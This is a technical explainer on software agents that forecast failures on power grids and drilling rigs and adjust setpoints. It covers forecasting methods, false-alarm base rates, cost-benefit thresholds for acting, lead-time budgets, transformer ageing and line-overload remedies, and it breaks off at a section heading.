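# Predictive remediation agents for power grids and drilling rigs

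## What the agents are and what they control

A predictive remediation agent is software that forecasts a failure on a power grid or a drilling rig and changes a control setting to prevent it. The setting is usually a setpoint, a target value that a machine's own controller maintains, such as a transformer's output voltage, the power a battery absorbs, the rotary speed of a drill string, or the rate of a mud pump. The software works through operational technology, the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, so a bad forecast can cause a harmful physical action as well as a misleading display. The name is not standard. The French grid operator RTE calls its version a zonal automaton, and drilling engineers tend to say automation or autonomy.

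Whatever they are called, these agents work in a cycle. The software measures the state of the equipment, forecasts how it will change, chooses an action, changes a setting, and checks the result against new measurements, which start the next cycle.

### One power line through the cycle

*Robust MPC for temperature management on electrical transmission lines* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018) simulates such a controller on two 90-kilovolt lines in an area of western France where new wind farms were about to add more power than the network could easily carry. Current heats the conductors, making them expand and sag towards the ground, and the heat can cause lasting damage. The temperature limit in this case was 55.7 °C.

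Every minute the controller measures the power flow and the temperature on both lines. It then forecasts the temperature from a heat balance:

ΔT = (P_J + P_S − P_C) · Δt / (m · c)

Here P_J is the heat from the current (resistance times current squared), P_S is the heat from the sun, and P_C is the cooling by the surrounding air. The conductor's mass per metre is m, and its heat capacity is c. The controller uses this equation to predict the conductor's temperature over the next ten minutes, in one-minute steps. Metal takes minutes to warm, so a rise in flow is a precursor, a measurable change that tends to come before the failure. The lead time is the time between a usable warning and the failure.

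The controller can charge a 15-megawatt battery at Isle Jourdain, which absorbs power, or order generators at Bellac to cut up to 30 megawatts of output, which grid engineers call curtailment. Each megawatt removed at Bellac takes 0.62 megawatts off the more heavily stressed line, compared with 0.36 for Isle Jourdain. Relieving that line by 5 megawatts therefore takes about 8 megawatts of curtailment or about 14 megawatts of battery charging. The battery responds at once, but a curtailment order takes about a minute to have an effect. The controller looks for the cheapest combination that keeps every forecast temperature under the limit, sends out only the first minute of that plan as new settings, then measures again and recalculates.

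With no action, the simulated line exceeded its limit. An ordinary predictive controller still let it exceed the limit slightly, and only a version with an extra margin for forecast error kept it below. That margin assumed power flows would stray by no more than 0.1 megawatt. Straub and colleagues wrote that 1 megawatt would be more accurate, but that designing a workable controller around that figure became difficult. The simulation illustrates the cycle clearly but is weaker evidence that the margin would hold in gusty weather.

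### The grid

A power grid tolerates only small, brief overloads. RTE (2025) contrasts it with a road network in its ten-year development plan. French operating rules have allowed 15% above a line's rating for one minute and 10% for five. According to *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018), this allowance applies only after an incident, such as the loss of a power station. If the overload outlasts the allowance, the line disconnects automatically. Its power then shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. Ratings traditionally assume worst-case weather, which wastes capacity on windy days, because the wind that drives the turbines also cools the lines.

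Transformers connect networks that run at different voltages. Many have a tap changer, a switch that raises or lowers the voltage on one side by changing the ratio between the windings while the transformer stays in service. *Subtransmission Grid Control via Online Feedback Optimization* (2022) describes a test area in the French grid with 58 branches and ten such transformers. Its controller adjusts the taps and the wind farms' active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. Voltage must stay within a set range for everything on the grid, from power stations to household appliances, to work properly.

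Operators also follow a rule called N-1 security, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major component. PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, simulates the loss of each major line and transformer in turn, according to the operating manual quoted in PS-Wiki's *Remedial Action Scheme* (2025). A line at 70% of its limit can need attention if losing a neighbouring line would take it to 120%. Many of the failures a grid agent is said to prevent would happen only if another component were lost first.

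The two classic remedies are redispatch and topology change. Redispatch changes the output of particular generators to relieve the network. According to RTE, Germany redispatched 24 to 32 terawatt-hours a year from 2020 to 2023, at a yearly cost of €1.4 billion to €4.3 billion. France redispatched about 2 terawatt-hours in 2024, for about €150 million. A topology change switches lines or substation connections so that power takes different paths. It is usually cheaper, as the software supplier N-SIDE notes, because redispatch means buying power or compensating someone.

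### The rig

A rig turns a drill bit at the end of a drill string, a chain of steel pipes that can be kilometres long and is slender enough to twist and vibrate along its length. Three machines at the surface drive it. The draw-works, a large winch, raises and lowers the string. It holds up part of the string's weight, and the rest, called the weight on bit, presses the bit into the rock. The top drive, a motor, sets the rotary speed. Pumps force drilling mud down the pipe and out through the bit, and the mud carries rock cuttings back up the gap around the pipe.

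More weight on the bit usually means faster drilling, up to a point. *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (Cayeux, Daireaux and colleagues, 2021) uses a model in which the drilling rate rises slowly at first as weight is added, then sharply, and finally levels off or falls. A poor combination of weight and rotation speed can also cause stick-slip, in which the bit repeatedly stops and then spins much faster than the motor above it.

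Pressure in the well has to stay within a safe range. If it drops below the pressure of the fluid in the rock, that fluid flows into the well, causing a kick that can become a blowout. If the pressure climbs too high, the rock fractures. Both pump rate and pipe movement affect the pressure. Pulling the pipe up lowers the pressure beneath it, and running it down raises it. Mud gels when it stops moving, so restarting the pumps too quickly after a pause sends a pressure surge down the well. The software of Cayeux and colleagues continuously computes the highest safe pump rate and reduces any request above it, whether from the driller or the automation.

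The French line controller receives the flow and temperature of its lines every minute. An agent on a drilling rig, however, must estimate much of the state it acts on, because most real-time sensors are at the surface and data from the bottom of the well often travels up as pressure pulses in the mud, a very slow channel.

### Four things an agent is not

Predictive maintenance uses the same kind of forecast as predictive remediation, but it ends in a work order. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, includes a fictional example in which software warns of a generator failure 30 days ahead. That leaves time to order a part and book a crew, which a ten-minute warning would not. The risk named in the example is that someone replaces equipment too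 early, whereas a wrong setpoint takes effect immediately. Software can combine maintenance and remediation, for example by lowering the load on a failing transformer until the repair crew arrives.

Protection is fast, fixed-logic equipment that disconnects or stops something once it detects a fault or a limit violation. According to Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, RTE's substation protection works on a scale of milliseconds, its area controllers on a scale of seconds, and its central optimisation on a scale of minutes to days. These layers can be distinguished by speed, but not by whether they act before or after a "failure", because the word can refer to more than one event. After an incident, a controller may start work on a line that is already over its limit and will disconnect in a minute. It is too late to prevent the overload, but the controller could still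 prevent the disconnection. Drilling has the same ambiguity. When torque on the drill string gets too high, the software of Cayeux and colleagues stops the rotation, unwinds the string and lifts the bit off bottom. The high torque is already a fault, but the pipe has not yet stuck or broken.

A remedial action scheme is a pre-programmed automatic grid response to a specific event that engineers have studied in advance, such as cutting a particular generator when a particular line trips. NERC (2014), the body that sets North American reliability standards, proposed to define it by its detection of "predetermined System conditions". An agent instead computes its response from current measurements. Sources disagree on whether these schemes are protection systems. An earlier draft, NERC's *Proposed Definition of "Remedial Action Scheme"* (2014), states that they "are not Protection Systems",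 but OpenEI's *Definition* of the older term, special protection system, calls the same thing an automatic protection system. In the Australian operator AEMO's *Draft Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022), the scheme acts after a contingency, meaning the loss of a component. The French automata curtail wind power both before and after a contingency, according to Artelys' *Power systems operations*, a contractor's account. After a contingency, schemes and agents therefore differ only in whether the software looks up its response or computes it.

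A performance optimiser seeks output, and avoids failure only as far as failure costs output. Cayeux and colleagues give a formula that makes this visible. Their software picks the series of actions A that minimises the expected time to reach the target depth:

Δt(A) = Σ t(a) + Σ P(e) · t_m(e)

The first sum is the time the actions take. The second adds up the probability of each possible incident e, such as a stuck pipe, multiplied by the time needed to fix it. Suppose a faster plan saves six hours but adds a 10% chance of an incident that takes fifty hours to fix. The expected loss is five hours, so the faster plan still has the lower expected total time. In the French temperature controller, the limit is a constraint, so a plan that breaks it is ruled out however much it would save.

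Real systems mix the two. The drilling software also has a safe operating envelope, a set of bounds on its settings that is separate from the formula. Grid constraints can also be soft. In their zonal paper, Straub and colleagues let the controller's plan exceed a line limit at a penalty, because a sudden jump in flow could otherwise leave the calculation with no solution.

### What kind of software

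The simplest agent is a fixed rule. In 2018, French practice in congested areas included curtailing either all or half of the local renewable generation, which is easy to check but wastes energy. A rule that acts at, say, 90% of a limit relies on a kind of forecast, which an engineer made once when they chose the threshold.

Physics-based predictive control, usually called model predictive control, is the method in the line example. It uses a model of the equipment and a short forecast, runs an optimisation, and repeats the process at every step. This work can be split between programs. *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes an RTE plan for three battery sites in which the local controller sends orders every five seconds but has no forecast of its own, and a scheduler above it handles N-1 analysis and preventive action.

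Reinforcement learning replaces the optimisation with trial and error. A program tries actions, normally in a simulator, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, to maximise its total reward over time. The trained policy selects actions quickly, but it stays within physical limits only as far as the reward trained it to, unless a separate check enforces them.

Language-model agents are the newest kind. A large language model reads a request, plans the work and calls other programs. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model should never supply the numbers, because training to predict the next word does not enforce the laws of circuits and the model can state a wrong voltage as fluently as a right one. In the paper's design, a trusted solver computes every quantity and a verification gate checks it before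 anyone sees it. One of the paper's agents, built to diagnose grids after a simulated loss of equipment, repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut total limit violations by 52.3%. This performance is useful to an engineer at a desk but well short of what unattended control would need. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

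CISA defines an AI agent as software that uses AI and machine-learning models to decide on and initiate actions. This definition excludes fixed rules and fits predictive control awkwardly. Both can still run the whole cycle from measurement to check, and they are the systems that have done so on the French grid.

### Who carries out the change

In advisory mode the software recommends a change and a person carries it out. N-SIDE's *Tertiary Voltage Control Optimization* describes an advisory demonstrator for the control room of the Belgian operator Elia, covering more than 1,000 substations and more than 100 tap-changing transformers. In closed-loop mode the software carries out the change itself and uses the new measurements to decide the next one. *Certification of MPC-based zonal controller security properties using accuracy-aware machine learning proxies* (Houdouin, Ruiz and colleagues,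 2024) describes RTE's closed-loop zonal controllers, which can operate batteries, switch the local network and curtail renewable output.

Agents also differ in how much chance a person has to stop an action. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each action. A human on the loop can watch and veto. A human out of the loop has no practical chance to intervene. Advisory mode always puts a human in the loop. Closed-loop mode can put a human on the loop or out of it, and the label on the diagram may be misleading. If a controller sends orders every five seconds, an operator who can switch it off is on the loop for the controller as a whole but out of the loop for any single order. CISA recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, but whether this is good advice depends heavily on how fast the equipment fails.

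Suppliers use "autonomous" for several of these arrangements. In an interview for JPT's *What you need to know about automation vs autonomy*, the drilling consultant John de Wardt said he had seen many company publications call systems autonomous when they were not. Akkaoui (2026), writing for the oilfield supplier SLB in *Where automation ends and truly autonomous drilling begins*, classes most current drilling technology as "advanced automation" and reserves "autonomy" for closed-loop systems that span the whole construction of a well. SLB's *Beyond automation* uses the word more loosely, for software that regulates a single workflow. Microsoft uses it for agents that predict equipment failures and schedule repairs, crews and spare parts, which is predictive maintenance and need not involve changing a setpoint. De Wardt, Cayeux and colleagues, in *Taxonomy Describing Levels of Autonomous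 Drilling Systems*, call a system autonomous if it has independent authority to make and execute decisions, even if it works alongside a human crew.

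## Predicting a failure early enough to act

An agent can prevent a failure only if its forecast comes early enough to act on and is right often enough to justify the action. Earlier forecasts tend to be less reliable, because the first signs of a failure are faint and look much like ordinary fluctuation. Engineers make these forecasts in four main ways, and working systems often combine them.

### Thresholds and trends

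The simplest forecast is a fixed threshold, set a little short of the point of danger. A trend forecast divides the remaining margin by the rate of change. If the French power line described earlier were at 50 °C and warming by 0.5 °C a minute, a straight-line trend would have it reach its 55.7 °C limit in about 11 minutes. It would probably reach the limit later, or never, because a hotter conductor sheds heat faster and its temperature levels off. Both methods need little data beyond a record of normal readings.

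Predictions go wrong when normal readings vary more than the warning sign does. The Chicago utility ComEd studied readings from customers' meters connected to 500,000 distribution transformers, the small units that supply streets and buildings. According to T&D World's *Predicting Distribution Transformer Failures*, a voltage change of just 5 volts can indicate a coming failure, yet two meters on the same transformer often differ by more than 10 volts at the same time. ComEd therefore had to work out a representative voltage for each transformer before it could look for changes. *Early signs of stuck pipe detection based on Crossformer* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar dilemma for drilling crews. Tight thresholds cause many false alarms, but loosening them can lead to late or missed detection.

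### Residuals

A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts. Subtracting the prediction removes the variation that the model can account for, so what remains is more likely to be a fault. *Maximizing the Value of Geothermal Data for Reducing Drilling Risks* (Montes, Ashok and van Oort, 2025) applies the idea to hook load, the weight hanging from the rig's hoist. As a crew lowers pipe into a well, the hook load should rise with each length added. If friction in the hole is holding up part of the pipe, the reading may stay flat, crossing no threshold but falling well below the model's prediction.

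Their software runs a drag model in reverse to find out how much friction would explain the reading. For pipe being pulled up a straight hole at an angle α from vertical, the model reduces to:

H − B = W · (cos α + μ · sin α)

H is the hook load, B is the weight of the hoisting gear, W is the weight of the string in mud, and μ is the friction factor. For a string weighing 1,000 kilonewtons in a hole inclined at 30°, a net load of 991 kilonewtons gives a friction factor of 0.25, and a later net load of 1,041 kilonewtons gives 0.35. A 5% rise in the load therefore corresponds to a 40% rise in the friction factor.

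This method needs a good physical description of the equipment but few examples of failure. Its weakness is that an error in the model looks like a fault in the well. The drag model ignores the drill string's bending stiffness. However, four of the five incidents that Montes and colleagues studied in Utah came mainly from the shape of the hole, sometimes because a stiff assembly met a bend, so they added separate measures of stiffness and curvature. Residuals can also respond slowly, so *Stuck-Pipe Prediction by Use of Automated Real-Time Modeling and Data Analysis* adds a rate-of-change check. The paper reports warnings an average of 38 minutes before sticking on four past shale wells.

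The model can also be learned from data. Cao and colleagues trained a neural network on normal drilling data from Volve, a Norwegian offshore field, and treated readings it predicted poorly as a warning. In two stuck-pipe cases, the warnings came 4.67 and 23.6 minutes ahead. The alarm threshold is roughly the average error in normal drilling plus two standard deviations. If those errors follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, about 2.3% of normal readings will exceed the threshold. At one reading every four seconds, that is about 20 an hour, although they may come in clusters. Such a network needs no examples of failure, but it can flag a harmless change that the driller made on purpose.

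### Classifiers trained on past failures

A classifier learns from labelled past data. Someone marks the periods that came before a failure, software summarises every period as a set of numbers called features, and a training program finds a rule that separates the marked periods from the rest. The system then applies the rule to new data to produce a score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen cut-off.

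In *POWERED III*, Strelzoff, Cvijic and colleagues built a classifier for 25 substations that a utility had identified as troublesome. Each site supplied about 600 hourly measurements. The team cut these to 14 and summarised them over the previous 3, 7, 14 and 21 days. They labelled each day by whether a service interruption followed within 21 days. The classifier is a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Voltage variation was among the strongest predictors, and the 7- and 14-day summaries were the most informative.

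Classifiers need many labelled failures and work best when the next failure resembles the earlier ones, but stuck-pipe incidents often differ from one another. D'Amicis, Pagani and colleagues (2023), in *Stuck pipe prediction from rare events in oil drilling operations*, found very different warning patterns before each incident. They first detect individual precursors, such as torque peaks and unexpected changes in hook load, and then use a statistical model to assign combinations of them to one of three alarm levels.

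### Remaining useful life

The fourth method estimates how long the equipment will last. For a power transformer, this often means estimating the life of the paper insulation around the windings, which ages faster when hot. Software estimates the paper's present condition from temperature, load and chemical tests of the oil, then projects its ageing under an assumed future load. Repeating the calculation with different plausible assumptions gives a probability distribution for the failure date. The project that preceded *POWERED III* combined electrical, thermal, chemical and environmental data to produce such distributions.

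An agent deciding whether to reduce load needs the probability of failure within the period its action would cover. It can calculate this from the distribution of remaining life, but not from the average alone. Suppose two transformers each have an expected remaining life of 24 months. One is wearing steadily and will fail between 20 and 28 months from now, so its chance of failing this month is zero. The other is exposed to random faults at a constant rate, so its chance of failing this month is about 4%.

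These estimates go wrong when the future load differs from the assumed load. They are also hard to check, because utilities replace many transformers before they fail. They can also miss failures that begin elsewhere on the grid. Strelzoff and colleagues shifted their focus from transformer condition to grid conditions partly because modern transformers last about 25 years and outside disturbances cause more interruptions than internal breakdowns. *Power Transformer Prognostics and Health Management Using Machine Learning* (2025), a review, presents remaining-life estimates mainly as a way to schedule maintenance, which suits forecasts measured in months or years.

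### The lead-time budget

Whatever the method, the warning has to leave time for everything that follows it:

lead time > detection + decision + actuation + process response

Detection time is the delay between the warning sign and the alarm. Decision time is how long software or a person takes to choose an action, actuation time is how long the equipment takes to carry it out, and process response time is how long the power line or well takes to change as a result. Lead time measured from the alarm already excludes detection time.

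On the French line, measurements are a minute apart and a curtailment order takes another minute to work, so almost two minutes can pass before an overload starts to fall. That may be too long for a 15% overload, which is allowed for only one minute, but soon enough for a 10% overload, which is allowed for five. The battery acts without the curtailment delay, but it still needs frequent measurements to be sure of meeting the one-minute deadline.

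On a rig, how early a warning must come depends on the remedy. Slowing the pipe takes effect almost immediately. Clearing rock cuttings takes much longer, because the mud has to carry them to the surface. If the mud rises at 30 metres a minute, that takes 100 minutes from 3,000 metres. The software of Montes and colleagues collects 30 seconds of data to identify what the rig is doing, then takes one to three seconds to make a prediction. In their test, the estimated risk rose over the 35 minutes before the pipe stuck at a depth of 683 metres. Even from that depth, clearing the cuttings would take about 23 minutes at the same mud speed, so a crew would have to start within 12 minutes of the first rise in risk, probably before it was clear enough to trigger an alarm. Montes and colleagues note that a warning alone may not tell the crew whether to slow down or stop.

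Published lead times can overstate how much warning a system gives. *Dynamic rough set learning for reliable early warning in industrial time-series systems* defines lead time as the interval from the first warning to the event. An alarm that was always on would have the longest lead time under this definition, so lead times mean little without a false-alarm rate. Average lead times also leave out failures that had no warning. One remedy is to require a minimum lead time. *Interpretable Event-Driven Multisensor Risk-Evolution Analysis for Methane Early Warning* counts a gas warning as a success only if it comes at least 60 seconds before the limit is crossed. A test of an agent could use the agent's own time budget as the minimum.

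### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a utility has 1,000 transformers, and 5 of them will fail this month. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 995. On average it gives 4.5 true alarms and 19.9 false ones, so only about 18% of its alarms are right. Even a fairly good detector gives mostly false alarms here, because healthy transformers outnumber failing ones by 199 to 1.

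Catching more failures would barely help, because even if the detector caught all five, only 20% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct while it caught 90% of failures, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.45%. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, since a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.5% accurate.

### When a forecast justifies an action

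An 18% chance of failure can still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability of failure, L the loss if it happens, e the share of failures that the action prevents, and C the expected cost of acting, including any harm the action may do. Without action, the expected loss is p × L. With action, it is p × (1 − e) × L, plus C. Acting is therefore worthwhile when:

p × e × L > C

With p = 0.18, e = 0.8 and L = $5 million, the expected benefit is $720,000. This easily justifies a $20,000 load reduction, but not disconnecting the transformer at a cost of $1 million. Even if disconnection were certain to prevent the failure, its expected benefit would be only $900,000.

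Dividing C by e × L gives the lowest failure probability at which each action is worth its cost: 0.5% for the load reduction and 25% for the disconnection. The underlying failure rate is also 0.5%, so reducing the load would break even on a transformer picked at random, and almost any informative alarm makes it worthwhile. To justify disconnection, a detector that catches 90% of failing transformers must wrongly flag less than about 1.4% of healthy ones.

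Weak forecasts can therefore justify cheap actions but not expensive ones. Because about 82% of these alarms are false, it also matters whether an action can be undone. A reversible action stops costing money once the alarm proves false, whereas an irreversible one costs the full amount either way. A cheap action also gives the utility time to get a better forecast. Suppose the utility reduces the transformer's load and then runs an oil test that detects 90% of failing units and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If the test's errors are independent of the detector's, a positive result raises the probability of failure from 18% to about 67%, which makes disconnection worthwhile. A negative result lowers the probability to about 2%.

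The cost of acting, C, is easy to underestimate. Reducing the load on one transformer usually moves it to others. If the shifted load has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million outage, C rises from $20,000 to $1.02 million and the action is no longer justified. Lead time affects the other side of the formula, because e, the action's effectiveness, falls to zero if the action comes too late.

False alarms also do harm that can't be measured one decision at a time. Oil & Gas Journal's *ML, hybrid risk models predict stuck pipe* considers a false alarm better than a missed event, but warns that crews will lose trust in a model that raises too many and stop using it. CISA adds that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

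In *Field proven AI/ML solutions, next step in the automation space?*, a webinar for petroleum engineers, Schaefer (2023), of a drilling-software supplier, similarly argued that classifiers of stuck-pipe risk still need human evaluation because they may be wrong, while software that adjusts drilling settings to improve speed is closer to ready for automation. Schaefer called the second kind "self-corrective". If a new weight on the bit slows drilling, the next measurements show it and the software can change the weight back. If a false stuck-pipe alarm stops the rig, the error is not exposed in this way, because the pipe would also stay free if the alarm had been correct and the intervention had worked.

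### A grid predictor and a stuck-pipe predictor

Strelzoff and colleagues had 18 months of data and 78 recorded interruptions. They trained their classifier on data from January 2024 to January 2025 and tested it on data from February 2025 onward. Splitting the data by date is a fairer test than splitting it at random, because neighbouring days resemble each other and a random test set would partly repeat the training data. At the chosen cut-off, the classifier caught about 80% of interruptions and had a false-positive rate of about 20%. The median warning came about eight days ahead, long enough for people to investigate and choose a response.

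A 20% false positive rate would flag about 5 of the 25 substations on an ordinary day, though the paper calls its false positives "minimal". The paper also reports zero false alarms, but only for four substations chosen as representative. The classifier caught eight of the ten interruptions at those four substations, but with so few events, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

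The share of flagged days that are correct depends on how the days before an interruption are counted. According to the paper, these days make up about 0.6% of the record, which would make only about 2% of flagged days correct. But 0.6% is roughly the share if each of the 78 interruptions counts as a single day. Counting all 21 days before each one, as the labels do, gives up to 12%, and about a third of flagged days would then be correct. The team adjusted the scores so that 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of interruption, and used 0.7 as the cut-off for an alert, so at least 70% of flagged days should be correct. Both results are well below that. An operator who used the score as p in the decision rule would be too willing to take expensive action.

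According to utility engineers, the interruptions the classifier predicts are mostly protective shutdowns, in which equipment disconnects because of stress on the grid, and not transformer breakdowns. The forecast could help an agent relieve that stress, but it does not show that the same measurements can predict transformer breakdowns.

*Research on Stuck Pipe Prediction Based on Supervised and Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined three neural networks and trained them on eight wells from one oilfield. It tested the combined model on two other wells, which is a stricter test than using held-back data from a well the model has already seen. The model wrongly flagged 7.7% of normal samples and missed 11% of stuck ones, and 95.9% of its alarms were correct.

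That precision would be much lower in ordinary drilling. The reported rates are consistent only if about two-thirds of the test samples were stuck, but normal samples outnumbered stuck ones by about ten to one in the full dataset. At that ratio, the same error rates give a precision of about 54%. If one sample in 1,000 were stuck, precision would be about 1%. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% also means more than four and a half minutes of false alarms per hour of normal drilling.

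Xia and colleagues do not report a lead time, and their model may be detecting stuck pipe more than predicting it. One of their rules checks whether the bit has stopped moving, the string has stopped turning and the hook load is swinging sharply, which describes a pipe that has already stuck.

Other studies report lead times but often omit false-alarm rates. Montes and colleagues tested their system on a well excluded from its training data, but they report no false-alarm rate, and they could not have estimated one reliably from a single trip that ended in a stuck pipe. JPT's *Wellbore Tubulars-2025* (2025) describes one predictor that gave eight minutes' warning and another, trained on 19 wells, that detected the stuck pipe in all 22 test wells with up to two hours' warning. The two-hour maximum is of limited use because an agent must be able to act within the shortest warning it will get.

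*Evaluation and Remediation of Data Quality for Drilling-Fluid Property Online Monitoring* is unusual in comparing its software with manual monitoring, though it covers contaminated drilling mud rather than stuck pipe. The software warned of 21 of 22 cases of carbon dioxide contamination, an average of 1.8 hours ahead. Manual monitoring had a 75% success rate and gave an average of 0.6 hours' warning. The software's reported false-alarm rate of 0.4% is harder to accept, because the paper says it divided by the number of events, and a single false alarm among 22 events would be 4.5%.

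JPT's *Review of Stuck Pipe Prediction Methods and Future Directions*, an abstract by Montes, Ashok and van Oort, reports that the field has no standard way to assess predictors, which makes them difficult to compare across studies. The review also found that some models were built with information that would not have been available during drilling, so their test results overstate how well they would perform on a rig.

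### Scarce failures and drift

Failures are rare because operators work hard to avoid them, and good records of failures are even rarer. JPT's *Drilling Automation and Innovation-2025* (2025) reports that fewer than 100,000 wells are drilled worldwide each year, and argues that the models therefore need a strong grounding in physics. The labels are also unreliable. D'Amicis and colleagues explain that crews write their logs by hand at irregular intervals, may leave out minor sticking, and sometimes record other problems as stuck pipe. The data do not include the driller's commands, so a change the driller made deliberately can look like a sign of coming failure. The same warning pattern may also lead to a stuck pipe with one crew but not with another that reacts sooner.

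*Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field* (2026) notes that automatic labelling rules can respond to sensor errors, producing labels that look as legitimate as those based on real physical events. To guard against this, the paper checks every label against a physical mechanism documented in the field's development plan and publishes the basis for each label so that others can dispute it.

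Researchers compensate for the shortage of failure examples in several ways. Cao and colleagues train their model only on data from normal drilling. Xia and colleagues use physical rules to remove misleading samples, which raised their combined model's accuracy from 82.6% to 90.1%. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found that its rule-based transformer software and AI models together predicted failures better and raised fewer false alarms on a large US fleet than either method alone.

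Xia and colleagues also give each stuck sample five times the weight of a normal one during training, so that the model does not neglect the rare cases. This weighting multiplies the predicted odds by about five, so a score of 50% from an otherwise well-fitted model would mean a real probability of about 17%. The score has to be corrected before it can be used as p in the decision rule.

Even a well-tested predictor can become less accurate through drift, when conditions no longer match those in its training data. CISA gives changes to a production process as one cause. On a grid, new wind farms or large new customers can change what normal voltage looks like over months. In a well, new rock or a different drilling assembly can change what normal readings look like within hours. An agent's own interventions also change the data later versions train on.

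Xia and colleagues acknowledge that engineers must reset some of their thresholds by hand for each oilfield area or rig, and that the model does not update itself from live data. Cao and colleagues recalculate their alarm threshold from recent drilling, which helps when the rock changes. But a slow failure can become part of the baseline. If cuttings build up gradually, the recent data include the extra friction, and the threshold rises with it.

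The failure rate can also drift while the detector stays the same. If better maintenance cut the utility's failures from five a month to two, the detector would still catch 90% of them and wrongly flag 2% of healthy transformers, but only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. A utility that kept using p = 0.18 would overestimate the benefit of acting by more than a factor of two.

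## Changing settings on the power grid

Grid equipment responds to commands at very different speeds, so the time left before a failure determines which settings an agent can usefully change. *Thinking fast and slow* (Mathur, 2026) gives a time of 16 to 32 milliseconds for a protective relay, the device that detects a fault and trips a circuit breaker. Automatic adjustment of generators takes seconds, and dispatch takes minutes. The zonal controller of Straub and colleagues has a delay of 1 second for a battery and 45 seconds for curtailment.

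| Action | Typical time | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| A relay trips a breaker | 16–32 milliseconds | A measured fault |
| A battery changes its output | About 1 second | A controller's order |
| Generators adjust to hold the grid's frequency | Seconds | Measured frequency |
| A wind or solar farm curtails output | About 45 seconds | A controller's order |
| Central software restores supply after a fault | Minutes | A relay's trip |
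| Power stations redispatch | Minutes or longer | A forecast or measured overload |

A relay acts on the fault it has just measured, so it doesn't need a forecast. A controller does need one when its orders take longer to work than it takes to decide. The controller of Straub and colleagues makes a decision every two seconds, so it makes 22 more before a curtailment order takes effect. It therefore has to forecast at least 45 seconds ahead, and it assumes that generation and demand will keep changing at the rate it last measured. It also has to keep track of orders that haven't taken effect yet. Otherwise it would detect that the line was still overloaded two seconds later and order the same cut again.

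Most forecasting agents on the grid work on a scale of seconds to minutes, using batteries, curtailment, tap changers, topology changes and redispatch. Breakers open in a fraction of a second, but working out which ones can safely open takes longer. Fast and slow controls can also work together. In one of Mathur's examples, the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid immediately correct a local voltage, then a slower central program resets the tap changers across the whole network.

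### Slowing the ageing of a transformer

A transformer usually gives an agent much more time. Heat makes its paper insulation brittle, and the damage is permanent. The loading guide of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, has a simple rule for ordinary insulation paper. Ageing doubles for every 6 °C above 98 °C at the hot spot, the hottest part of the winding:

V = 2^((θ − 98) / 6)

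V is the ageing rate compared with the rate at 98 °C, and θ is the hot-spot temperature. At 110 °C the paper ages four times as fast, and at 86 °C a quarter as fast.

Suppose the insulation would last another ten years at a constant 98 °C. Each day the hot spot spends six peak hours at 110 °C and the other 18 hours at 86 °C. The peak uses up 24 hours of life (6 × 4) and the rest of the day uses 4.5 (18 × ¼). Each day therefore uses up 28.5 hours of life, which shortens the forecast to 8.4 years. An agent could run extra fans during the peak or shift some of the load, such as car charging, to other hours.

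| Plan | Hot spot at peak | Hot spot otherwise | Life used per day | Forecast life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 110 °C | 86 °C | 28.5 hours | 8.4 years |
| Extra cooling | 104 °C | 86 °C | 16.5 hours | 14.5 years |
| Shifted load | 98 °C | 89 °C | 12.4 hours | 19.4 years |

In this example the six peak hours cause 84% of the ageing, so a modest change during those hours has a large effect. Shifting load to a neighbouring transformer helps less than shifting it to another hour, because the second transformer then ages faster. If its hot spot rises from 98 °C to 104 °C during the peak, it loses an extra six hours of life a day.

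The forecast is sensitive to small errors in temperature, which utilities often estimate from the oil temperature and the load. An error of 3 °C changes the ageing rate by about 41%, so the 8.4 years could be anywhere from 5.9 to 11.9. But a constant error multiplies every row of the table by the same factor, so the agent can still rank the plans correctly when its dates are wrong.

The agent can also use the rule to justify letting a transformer run hot. Two hours at 122 °C use up 32 hours of insulation life, which may be acceptable if it keeps a town supplied after another transformer has failed. But the rule covers only slow ageing. At around 140 °C, gas bubbles can form in the oil and cause a sudden breakdown, so the agent also needs a fixed temperature limit.

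### Relieving an overloaded line

An overloaded line gives the agent minutes at most, and the remedy may overload something else. The steps below use invented numbers.

1. Forecast the loading. Line A has a limit of 100 megawatts and carries 96. The wind is rising, and with no action the line will carry 108 megawatts in ten minutes.
2. List candidate actions. The agent could curtail a wind farm by 20 megawatts, open line B, or split a nearby substation into two separate parts.
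3. Simulate each action. Each megawatt of curtailment takes 0.6 megawatts off line A, bringing it down to 96. Line B carries 40 megawatts, and opening it takes 0.3 megawatts off line A for each of them, which also brings A to 96. But it adds 0.5 megawatts for each of them to line C, raising C from 72 to 92, above its limit of 90. Splitting the substation brings A to 94 and C to 85.
4. Choose. Opening line B fails the test. The split wastes no wind energy, so it is cheaper than curtailment, provided the split network would still survive the loss of another component.
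5. Apply the action.
6. Recheck. If the flow on line A has not fallen as predicted, the agent still has curtailment available. Once the wind drops, it can rejoin the substation.

The multipliers in step 3 come from a simplified model in which flows change in proportion to power injected or withdrawn. This makes them quick to calculate, and Straub and colleagues use them throughout their controller. But the model ignores voltage and losses, so an agent with enough time should also run the best candidates through a full power-flow simulation.

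### Narrowing the choice of topologies

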